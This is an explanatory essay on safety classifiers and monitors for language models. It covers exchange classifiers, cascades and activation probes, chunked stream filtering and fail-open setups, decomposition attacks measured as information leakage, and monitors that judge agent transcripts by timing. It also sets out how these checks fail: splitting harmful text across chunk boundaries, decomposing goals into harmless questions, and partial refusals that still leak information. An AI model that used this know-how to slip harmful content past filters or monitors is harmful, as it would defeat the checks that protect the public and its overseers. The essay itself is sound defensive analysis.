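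Anthropic's later filters, which also read the request and answer together, provide some further evidence. Across all three newer systems, participants found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 18.6 expected at the old rate. If nothing had improved, a difference at least that large would have occurred by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. But much else had changed by then. The later programmes replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading lists, which should have made the attackers more effective. They also stopped counting queries against a budget, which may have led participants to send more queries and so find fewer vulnerabilities per query.

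The counts are therefore some evidence for the exchange classifier, but they don't establish how much it helps. The argument about missing information is stronger, because no training can teach a classifier to use a request it never receives.

### The cost of a cascade

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which an exchange classifier that uses less compute runs before the one that uses more. If the first classifier flags an exchange, the cascade sends it to the second instead of refusing, so the first threshold can be low enough to flag many harmless exchanges.

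Let the second classifier cost 1 unit per exchange, the first cost *c*, and the share of exchanges escalated be *e*. The average cost is then *c* + *e*. In Anthropic's cascade the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic:

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.433.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that 0.433, or about 77%, even though it is meant to be the lightweight classifier. Halving the compute it uses would reduce the total by 38%, while halving the share of escalated traffic would reduce it by only about 12%.

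The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but not all of that reduction came from the cascade. A more efficient second-stage classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced compute threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the rest.

A cascade also changes how errors combine. When any of several stages can block a request, an attacker has to get past all of them. In a cascade both classifiers have to flag an exchange before the service blocks it, so their recalls multiply. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches

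0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931,

or about 93%. If both classifiers read everything, either could block, and they failed independently, the same two would miss only 0.02 × 0.05, or one harmful exchange in 1,000.

A miss at the first stage is final, because the second classifier never receives the exchange. An attacker who fools the first classifier, which uses less compute and is usually weaker, does not have to fool the second. Even a perfect second stage would raise recall in this example to only 98%. False positive rates multiply in the same way, which is an advantage, since a harmless exchange has to trigger both classifiers before the user gets a refusal.

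Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the classifier flagged the vast majority of examples from their earlier red-teaming. Estimating the first stage's recall requires deliberately attacking it. Misuse is so rare that sending a random sample of unflagged live traffic to the second classifier would be nearly useless for this purpose. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, one in 100,000 is harmful, and the first stage misses 2% of the harmful ones. It then misses one harmful exchange every five days, and a 1% random sample of the unflagged traffic would include one of these about every 500 days.

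Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade over 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier, which uses more compute. No participant in the bounty programme found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal bypasses of the cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

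OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that checks whether the content concerns a sensitive topic, such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute runs. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts at misuse instead. When the text is plain, a sensitive topic is easier to detect than misuse, but a topic classifier would presumably also escalate many students' questions.

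### Reading the model's own activations

Since the first stage dominates the cost, Cunningham and colleagues looked for a first stage that costs almost nothing. While a model reads and writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the token at position *t*, with activations *ψ*ₜ,

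*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*, and *p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)).

Here *W* holds the weights and *b* is a constant. The score *z*ₜ, called a logit, is positive when the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not, and *p*ₜ is the corresponding probability.

A probe adds only the multiplication and addition, because the guarded model has to compute the activations anyway. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

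A probe works on the computations of the model that is processing the request, so no separate system has to reassemble the request and reconstruct how the model interprets it. In this it resembles the detectors Ptacek and Newsham described that run on the receiving machine and get their information from its operating system. They contrasted these with network detectors, which have to guess how the receiver will interpret the packets. However, harmfulness may not be recoverable from the activations by so simple a method. Building a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that buys a model through an API normally lacks, and each model needs its own probe.

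When a probe scores every token, a single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −5 and one scores +10, the average is about −4.1, which is too low to flag the answer. If all 16 score +2, the average is +2. Much longer windows worked less well. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running score and so needs only one stored number. The guard from Lenin and colleagues ends the stream as soon as a single token scores high enough, so one odd token can cut off a harmless answer.

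The other problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange at every point. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other. This pushes the probe towards giving the paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each position its own weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With *z̄*ₜ as the averaged logit, the weight is

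*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all positions *s*, and *τ* controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. They used *τ* = 1. If the averaged logits at three positions are −4, −4 and +3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided that it recognises the harm when it comes. In a harmless exchange the same weighting falls on the probe's most confident mistake. That suits a streaming filter, in which one false flag is enough to cut off an answer.

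The researchers tested probes on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. At a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%. The probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Using fewer layers, or leaving out either the averaging or the weighting, made the probe worse.

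Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier gave better results than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This suggests that a builder adding another check may gain more from a different source of information than from another text classifier trained on the same examples.

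These tests are easier for the filters than live attacks would be, because stored attacks cannot adapt to the probe. The tests also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even after the model had written something harmful, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the true attack success rate may be higher.

### The complete system

In the final version, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the service acts on a weighted sum of the two logits, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Neither logit easily dominates the sum. For example, if the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −4, the sum is −0.15, close to the middle of the scale.

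| System | Guarded model | Compute (old filter = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

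The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The final system needs about one fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier uses on its own, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions. At the old filter's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the final system is stronger than the two before it.

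Anthropic measured the 0.05% figure in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without acting on its verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the filter in Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Cunningham's team also rebuilt that design, and their version refused only 0.073%, which means that much of the drop came before the exchange classifier was introduced. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, although the measurements come from different periods. Because nobody labelled the flagged exchanges as harmful or harmless, the figure only sets an upper limit on wrongly blocked traffic, one exchange in 2,000, and does not measure recall.

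### Checking a stream in chunks

An exchange classifier with a cache processes the answer as it grows, using the whole conversation as context. Many commercial filters instead check a streamed answer in chunks, so harmful text can be split across two chunks, much as a network attack can be split across packets.

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it checks output in batches of 200 tokens by default and includes the last 50 tokens of each batch in the next check. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, the second covers 151 to 400, and so on. This overlap lets a check read a whole sentence when it spans two batches.

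The overlap determines how long a passage can be before it risks being cut. With a 50-token overlap, every passage of up to 51 tokens appears complete in at least one check. A 52-token passage can start one token before the overlap and end one token after it, so neither check contains all of it. The table applies this to NVIDIA's three example settings.

| Example setting | New tokens per check | Tokens carried over | Longest passage certain to be read whole | Checks for a 1,000-token answer |
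|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | 51 tokens | 5 |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 21 tokens | 20 |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 76 tokens | 4 |

Longer passages may still fall inside one check by chance. Under the default setting, a 100-token passage that starts at a random point in a long answer has about a 75% chance of being read whole, compared with about 50% without the overlap. The overlap makes the classifier read about 25% more text. Raising the overlap to the length of the chunk guarantees that one check will cover any passage of up to 201 tokens at the default size, but the classifier then reads almost everything twice.

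Chunk size also affects waiting time. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that 128-token chunks reduce delay but may miss violations that cross a boundary. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway that connects applications to Amazon's filter, explains that a smaller buffer lets the filter reject an answer sooner but requires more calls to it. For AI agents on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets the default interval at 50 characters, or about eight to ten English words. At that size, the result depends almost entirely on whether the filter also receives earlier text.

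A separate setting controls whether the user receives each chunk before or after it is checked. By default, NeMo Guardrails sends the chunk before checking it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the opposite default, where the service holds each chunk until the scan finishes. Customers can switch to an asynchronous mode that sends text immediately and blocks only what follows a violation. Microsoft also buffers text by default on Azure and offers an asynchronous filter that avoids the delay. Content that is dangerous in itself should be checked before it is sent, despite the delay.

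A 50-token overlap does not help when the pieces of a disguised answer lie far apart. If one part comes in the second paragraph and another in the tenth, the filter never checks both together. A detector that reassembles only neighbouring packets has the same limitation. If running an exchange classifier on the whole stream is impractical, a service could still check the complete conversation once after the answer ends. That is too late to withhold the text, but the service can still stop the next answer or send the conversation to a reviewer. Whether such a check can follow a goal over many turns is a separate problem.

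An assessor should also find out what happens when a check does not run. Ptacek and Newsham called a security system "fail-open" if traffic continues without protection when the system breaks down, and noted that a detector that only watches the network always fails this way. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an Azure request would still complete, unfiltered, if the filter was down or too slow, and the response would include an error message indicating this. Cunningham and colleagues found during their own red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could work as well as a deliberate bypass. An assessor can test for this by switching off each classifier in a test environment, or delaying its result past the time limit, and checking whether the answer still reaches the user.

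## Measuring what permitted answers add up to

In a decomposition attack, the attacker can put together what the service meant to withhold even if an exchange classifier judges every exchange correctly.

A treasure hunt illustrates the problem. An organiser hides a prize in one of eight drawers in a cabinet. Each drawer is on the left or right, in the upper or lower half, and either wide or narrow, with one drawer for each combination. A helper answers players' questions, and a checker blocks any answer that identifies the drawer. A player asks about each of the three features separately. Each answer alone leaves four possible drawers, so the checker allows all three, and the player then knows where the prize is.

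The checker applied its rule correctly, so a more accurate checker would have given the same verdicts. The rule assesses one answer at a time, while the organiser cares about what a player knows at the end.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a particular forbidden output, and each output scores 1 if it is in the forbidden set and 0 otherwise. An inferential adversary chooses a series of requests whose answers together reveal as much as possible about a forbidden question. The checker in the treasure hunt would get a perfect score on a test that only counted forbidden outputs.

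Privacy researchers met this problem earlier. Data holders used to rely on removing names from records before publishing them, but combinations of the remaining details could still identify people. One response was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published data can reveal about any one person. Glukhov and colleagues propose a similar limit for the answers of language models.

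### Information gain in bits

Their measure compares what an attacker believes before and after using the service. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to the forbidden question beforehand, and *p*₁ the probability after all the service's answers have arrived. The "impermissible information leakage" is

*p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀),

in bits. The logarithm counts how many times the attacker's belief doubled, and the factor *p*₁ lowers the score of an attacker who remains unsure. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores 2.85 bits and the second only 0.03.

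For a limit that holds in advance, Glukhov and colleagues use an average, the expected leakage. For each set of answers that the service might return, they add up

*p*₁(*a*) × log₂(*p*₁(*a*) / *p*₀(*a*))

over every forbidden answer *a*, and then average the totals according to how likely each set is. In the treasure hunt the limit has to hold wherever the prize is, so all eight drawers count as forbidden answers.

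| Answers received | Drawers left | Belief in the right drawer | Gain on the right drawer | Expected leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The fourth column shows why a test has to score the whole set of answers. Scored separately, each of the three answers raises the belief from 1/8 to 1/4 and gains 0.25 bits. These scores add up to 0.75 bits, but the answers together gain 3 bits. For the expected leakage, in the last column, the separate values do add up to the value for the whole set in this example.

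Even the expected leakage from separate answers cannot always be added to get the total. Suppose there are only two drawers, and the organiser tosses a coin, with heads standing for the left drawer and tails for the right. One answer reveals how the coin landed. Another reveals whether the prize is in the drawer that matches the coin. Either answer alone leaves the odds at 50:50 and leaks 0 bits, but together they reveal the drawer, which is 1 bit. A monitor that measured each answer separately and added the results would report no leakage.

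The limit that Glukhov and colleagues prove allows for this. If no single answer has an expected leakage above *ε*, then *k* answers leak at most

*k* × *ε* + a dependence term.

The dependence term measures how much the answers reveal about one another once the forbidden answer is known. In the coin example it is 1 bit. In the treasure hunt with eight drawers it is zero, because the prize's position determines every answer. Glukhov and colleagues suggest it could also be zero for a model whose answers all follow from a single true fact. An assessor would have to justify that assumption before relying on *k* × *ε* alone.

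The same answers give different people different amounts of information. Someone who is already 97% sure of the correct answer can gain at most 0.04 bits, while someone who gives it a one in eight chance can gain 3. The starting belief should therefore include whatever the attacker can learn without the service, from textbooks, search engines or other models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that attackers can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. A developer who tests one model in isolation measures neither the attacker's real starting point nor what the attacker can do with the answers afterwards.

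Glukhov and colleagues applied their measure to multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that safety classifiers had flagged, and found that permitted answers could raise an attacking model's belief in the correct choice. The multiple-choice format makes the measurement possible because the tester can read the probability that the attacking model assigns to each option. Real goals rarely come with a complete list of possible answers. Knowing the right option is also far from enough to carry out a plan, and the experts who built the question set did not consider its contents explicitly dangerous.

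### Withholding answers at random

To show how a service could keep leakage under a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique that protects people's privacy in surveys. The service returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something that reveals nothing, such as an empty reply. If *L* is the most that any single answer could leak on average, the service sets

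*t* = *ε* / *L*,

or *t* = 1 if *L* is already below *ε*. The choice to withhold is independent of the content, so an empty reply gives no hint about the answer.

Suppose the organiser of the treasure hunt wants three answers to leak no more than 0.3 bits in total, and no permitted answer can leak more than 1 bit. Then *ε* and *t* are both 0.1, so the helper answers one question in ten. Someone who asks about the cabinet for an innocent reason gets an answer just as rarely. If an empty reply is useless to that person, the service keeps exactly a fraction *t* of its usefulness, here 10%.

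The limit also has to count repeated attempts. A player who asks each of the three questions ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting any given answer, and the expected leakage rises to 1.95 bits. To keep 30 requests under 0.3 bits, the organiser would have to lower *t* to 0.01, and honest users would get answers to about one request in a hundred.

An average can also hide rare but complete failures. With *t* = 0.1, one player in 1,000 gets all three answers on the first attempt and learns where the prize is, even though the average is still 0.3 bits. That may be acceptable for a treasure hunt, but for a goal that could kill many people, a service would want to limit the worst outcome as well as the average.

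Random withholding is a crude method, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on usefulness that applies to any mechanism that keeps the expected leakage of each answer below *ε*. What an honest user can learn from one answer is at most the sum of three amounts:

- the allowed leakage *ε*
- the part of the user's question that would remain open even if the user knew the forbidden answer
- whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers to the attacker's question

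A carpenter who wants to know which half of the cabinet holds the prize is asking for 1 bit. Knowing the prize's position would completely answer that question, and every drawer here is a forbidden answer, so the second and third amounts are zero. With *ε* = 0.1, the carpenter can learn at most 0.1 bits from a reply. Someone who asks which of four colours the cabinet is wants 2 bits that are unrelated to the prize. The limit for that person is 2.1 bits, so they can get a full answer. The limit therefore restricts honest questions that overlap with the forbidden one, though it doesn't affect everyone equally. How much blocking a service can tolerate when it can't tell such users apart is a separate calculation.

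None of this gives a builder a usable value of *t*. Calculating *L* means finding the most revealing answer to any possible request, for every attacker the service is meant to stop, whatever that attacker already knows. Glukhov and colleagues offer random withholding as an example of a mechanism with a guarantee, but the defences they test are ordinary filters and specially trained models. The measure is easier to use than the guarantee, since a tester can choose one forbidden question and one attacking model and compare the model's beliefs before and after it receives the permitted answers.

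### A limit on how far composed risk can move

Better AI models give more complete and precise answers, including to harmless-looking questions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this makes decomposition more dangerous. It describes an attacker who asks *k* permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers by a fixed method. The composed risk *R* is the probability that the combined result is in a forbidden set.

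*R* is compared with *R*\*, the composed risk if the answers came from a reference distribution. This idealised distribution is the one that training would reproduce with unlimited data and a large enough model. It can contain all the ingredients of a forbidden result even if nobody wrote the whole result down.

The theorem limits the distance between the two risks:

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k* × *Δ* / 2).

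Here *Δ* is the model's excess loss, the amount by which its average prediction error on reference answers exceeds the lowest possible error. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The proof has four steps.

1. The excess loss equals the average relative entropy between the reference answers and the model's answers, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
2. Because the sessions are separate, the answers are independent of one another, and the differences for *k* answers add up to *k* × *Δ*.
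3. Combining the answers cannot increase this total, since the attacker combines both sets in the same way.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts relative entropy into probability. If two distributions differ by *D* nats, the probability of any event differs by at most √(*D*/2).

With five questions and an excess loss of 0.001 nats, the limit is √0.0025, or 0.05. If the reference risk were 40%, the model's risk would lie between 35% and 45%.

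Larger models are not always riskier. Liao and colleagues assume that excess loss doesn't rise as models grow, which narrows the range around *R*\* but doesn't determine where in that range a model falls. Suppose a smaller model has an excess loss of 0.004 nats. Its risk then lies between 30% and 50%, so it could be 48% while the larger model's is 36%. If the training data lack the ingredients for a forbidden result, *R*\* is close to zero, and imitating the reference more closely brings the risk closer to zero. The theorem supports only a narrower warning, that where the ingredients are present, a model that closely imitates its training data will have nearly the same composed risk as the data.

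The limit is often too loose to use, because *Δ* applies to a whole answer and not to a single token. If answers are 200 tokens long and the excess loss is 0.01 nats per token, *Δ* is 2 nats per answer, and the limit for five questions is √5, or about 2.24. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the theorem provides no information in this case. With five questions, it is informative only when *Δ* is below 0.4 nats per answer, or 0.002 nats per token at this length.

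Trained refusals can also push a model outside the useful range. Suppose a model refuses half of all questions at random and otherwise answers exactly like the reference, which never refuses. Its excess loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and for five questions the limit is 1.32, which again rules nothing out. If the attacker needs all five answers and has one try at each, the refusals reduce the composed risk to 1/32 of *R*\*. So the theorem can hold even when refusals work very well. It also assumes that the attacker chooses all the questions in advance, but a real attacker can use each answer to choose the next question.

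Liao and colleagues tested the mechanism on harmless text. They took 100 sets of instructions from the how-to website WikiHow, broke them into separate facts, and added only the facts to the training data of small language models. Wider models gave a higher probability to the complete instructions, which were not in any model's training data. It is less clear how much of this came from the scattered facts, because the paper describes the control in two different ways. In the main text, the control instructions also had their facts in the training data. In the appendix, the control is a model trained on other facts and tested on the same instructions, which would be the more informative comparison.

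### A comparison on 600 goals

Liao and colleagues then compared eight existing models on 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas. For each goal, every model answered the same five neutrally worded questions, and a single separate model combined each model's answers. Four other language models judged the results. In the main comparison, these judges chose which of two combined answers to the same goal would help more, and at least three of the four had to agree. They also rated each combined answer on its own, from 0 to 1, for how convincing and specific it was.

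| Model that answered the questions | Outright refusals | Partial refusals | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.20% | 1.23% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73% | 4.47% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.17% | 4.10% | 0.960 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.87% | 3.50% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.20% | 11.20% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.37% | 8.70% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.07% | 4.97% | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80% | 19.23% | 0.980 |

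The number in each Qwen3 and Gemma3 name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Within both families, the answers of larger models often combined into a more useful result, in both the paired comparisons and the ratings. This happened even though the larger models refused more of the questions than the smallest model in their family. But models of different sizes can differ in their training data and safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

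The ratings distinguish poorly between strong models. Each judge gave the highest rating to between 69% and 90% of the combined answers. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, averaged 0.845. Its answers may have been that useful, but the judges may also have been generous, or the combining model may have added its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the supplied answers. A run with five blank answers would have helped to separate these explanations, but Liao and colleagues report neither that baseline nor a comparison with asking for the goal directly. Their experiment therefore measures how useful the combined text looks, without subtracting a "before" value as Glukhov and colleagues do.

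### Partial refusals

GPT-5.2 refused outright less often than DeepSeek-Chat but had by far the most partial refusals, in which a model declines or warns and still gives some relevant information. It was still competitive in the paired comparisons and had the highest average rating. DeepSeek-Chat did worse than the larger Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the paired comparisons, and Liao and colleagues link this to its outright refusals, which left little to combine.

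Suppose the helper in the treasure hunt replies, "I can't say where the prize is, but there is nothing in the upper half." This sounds like a refusal and might be counted as a success for the checker, but it rules out four of the eight drawers, just as a plain answer would. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted refusals by how replies looked, so their count could miss information revealed this way.

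Partial refusals made up 19.23% of GPT-5.2's answers (577 of 3,000), which is not the share of goals affected. Since there were five answers per goal, they could have affected as few as 116 of the 600 goals or as many as 577. This matters to an assessor because partial refusals clustered on a few goals suggest that the model detects certain subjects, while refusals spread thinly over many goals leave most of each set of answers intact.

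A partial refusal, such as general information with a warning, may be the right reply when the person asking may have a good reason. But a filter's score should depend on the information it let through, whatever the tone of the reply.

### How far to trust the comparison

The judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four preferred the same model for 485 of the 600 goals, or 81%. Four judges choosing at random would reach such a majority 62.5% of the time. All four agreed on 123 goals, or 20.5%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.066 for this pair. It was between about 0.2 and 0.43 for most other pairs, so those results are somewhat more reliable, though the judges were still far from unanimous.

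Adding more language-model judges would not settle whether the combined answers work, because language models can give high scores to text that is detailed and confident but wrong. No human experts checked the results, and Liao and colleagues say expert review is needed before the scores are used as evidence of real harmful capability. Until then, the comparison is reasonable evidence that better models supply better pieces under one fixed procedure, but weak evidence of how dangerous the assembled result would be.

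The experiment also does not show how often people attempt decomposition. Liao and colleagues had no access to a commercial service's logs, either for this comparison or for their proposed method of retrieving related requests from separate sessions.

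## Following a task through one conversation or agent run

When all the pieces of a harmful goal arrive in one conversation, a monitor can judge the requests together. If the model is an agent, the monitor can judge its actions too.

### A monitor that rereads the conversation

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Each time the user sends a message or a tool returns a result, such as a web page, a language model reads all the messages and results so far and returns a probability that they are malicious as a whole. It does not read the agent's replies. If the robot builder asked all three questions in one conversation, this monitor would read the one about distance sensors together with those about batteries and motors.

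The researchers wrote nine versions of the monitor's prompt. The simplest asks only for the probability. Others add a list of harm categories or eight worked examples. One asks the model for up to five guesses at the user's goal, each with its own probability of harm, and the highest probability becomes the score.

The DecomposedHarm test data include harmful agent tasks adapted from AgentHarm, an existing test set. Each task became a series of harmless-looking requests, which people checked. The agent part of the data has 582 harmful series and 583 benign ones, which are ordinary multi-step tasks. In each harmful series, a label marks the request that makes the goal achievable. This is the last request in 479 series, and in the other 103 it is followed by one to six more.

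DecomposedHarm gives a monitor credit for any flag at or before the marked request. A monitor that flags the first request of a harmful series therefore gets full credit, even if that request only asks for a web search.

### From requests to transcripts

Pramod and colleagues used DecomposedHarm to build a benchmark that also measures when a monitor raises its flag. The original data contain only the user's messages, so they had Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, write the agent's replies and tool calls and invent the tools' results. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts:

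- 1,165 based directly on DecomposedHarm, of which 582 are harmful
- 582 harmful ones with unrelated benign requests inserted
- 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts that stop early because the agent refuses
- 2,828 that contain a prompt injection, a harmful instruction that reaches the agent through a tool result, such as an email it reads, instead of coming from the user

They tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompts for general language models, including the nine from Chen and colleagues. The other three used guard models, which developers train as safety classifiers.

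Gemma was given the harmful goal in its instructions so that it would interpret ambiguous requests as the attacker intended. This could have left clues in the transcripts that a real agent would not leave. When the researchers regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without showing Gemma the goal, one monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 of the originals. A leak of the goal is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But Gemma wrote both versions, so a monitor could still be relying on patterns specific to its writing.

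### What AUC measures

The main measure in such comparisons is AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A transcript's score is the highest score the monitor gave at any point in it.

Suppose three harmful transcripts score 9, 8 and 5, and two benign ones score 6 and 3. Pairing each harmful transcript with each benign one makes six pairs. The harmful transcript scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

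AUC allows monitors to be compared without choosing a threshold, but a monitor with a high AUC can still be unusable. Suppose every harmful transcript gets the top score of 10, but so do 10% of the benign ones, and the rest score lower. The AUC is 0.90 + 0.10/2 = 0.95, yet any threshold that catches even one harmful transcript also flags at least 10% of benign ones.

This problem occurred in the benchmark, where false-positive limits stricter than 10% ruled out most of the monitors. Pramod and colleagues ran three core monitors on both decomposition and injection, with Gemma as the judge. At a 2% limit, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold.

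AUC also doesn't measure timing. It is the same whether a monitor gives a harmful transcript its highest score at the first message or after the damage is done.

### The harm window

To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues mark three of the agent's messages in each harmful transcript:

- *E*, where the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself
- *O*, where it first commits to the user's final goal
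- *X*, the first tool call at or after *O*, which carries out the goal

The harm window runs from *E* to *X*. Let *t*\* be the first message whose score reaches the threshold. The flag is early if *t*\* < *E*, timely if *E* ≤ *t*\* ≤ *X*, and late if *t*\* > *X*. Recall counts all three kinds of flag, so it equals the sum of their shares. The interval score counts only timely flags.

An agent in the benchmark usually announces a step before it calls the tool, so flagging the announcement can still prevent the step.

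One harmful transcript has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, with *E* = 25, *O* = 67 and *X* = 68. The table shows what a first flag at different points would achieve.

| First flag | Timing | What the service could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | Early | All the harm, but there is hardly any evidence yet |
| Message 14 | Early | All the harm; the agent has drafted deceptive text but sent nothing |
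| Message 25 | Timely | All the harm |
| Message 67 | Timely | The final goal, but not the harm done on the way |
| Message 71 | Late | Nothing |

Flags at messages 25 and 67 get the same interval score, although the agent does a lot of damage between them. A flag at message 14 gets no credit, although most service operators would be glad to stop the agent there. The window is also unusually wide here, at 44 messages, compared with a median of ten for decomposition and two for injection, so timely flags are easier to interpret in most other transcripts.

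The position of *E* is a judgement made by Claude Opus 5, which labelled every harmful decomposition transcript without seeing the mark from DecomposedHarm. It found no action that was harmful in itself in 105 of the 1,164 transcripts, and the researchers left these out of the timing results. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 transcripts and chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. No person labelled any of the transcripts, so a flag just outside the window may reflect a debatable label.

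### High recall, early flags

The table shows results for seven of the monitors on decomposition. The last column gives the results when the timing test was repeated with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B as the judge. Each figure uses the best threshold for that measure with a false-positive rate of up to 10%. That threshold can differ between recall and timely flags, so subtracting the timely-flag figure from recall does not give the share of badly timed flags.

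| Monitor | AUC (Gemma) | Recall (Gemma) | Timely flags (Gemma) | Timely flags (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only, judges the action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Full history, judges the intent of all the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 28.1% |
| Full history, judges the current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 51.4% |
| Picks out quotes, then judges the quotes | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
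| Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 23.3% |
| The same prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% | 21.0% |
| The simplest prompt, changed to judge the action | 0.911 | 93.7% | 34.2% | 53.8% |

The monitor that judges intent has the highest AUC and recall with Gemma, but at best only one in six of its first flags is timely. The monitor with the best timing in the table has only slightly more than half of its first flags timely. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, so first flags rarely came after the harm was complete.

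How much an early flag matters depends on what triggered it. The intent monitor often flagged the user's request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, which is a good moment to intervene but falls one message before the window. When the researchers started the window four messages earlier, the scores of five monitors rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. Other early flags fell on preparatory steps, and in one of 21 that the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had appeared in the conversation.

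A monitor that flags harmful conversations early may also stop legitimate projects that begin with the same preparatory steps. The false-positive rate already counts the benign conversations in the test that the monitor stops, so early flags are mainly a warning about benign conversations the test leaves out.

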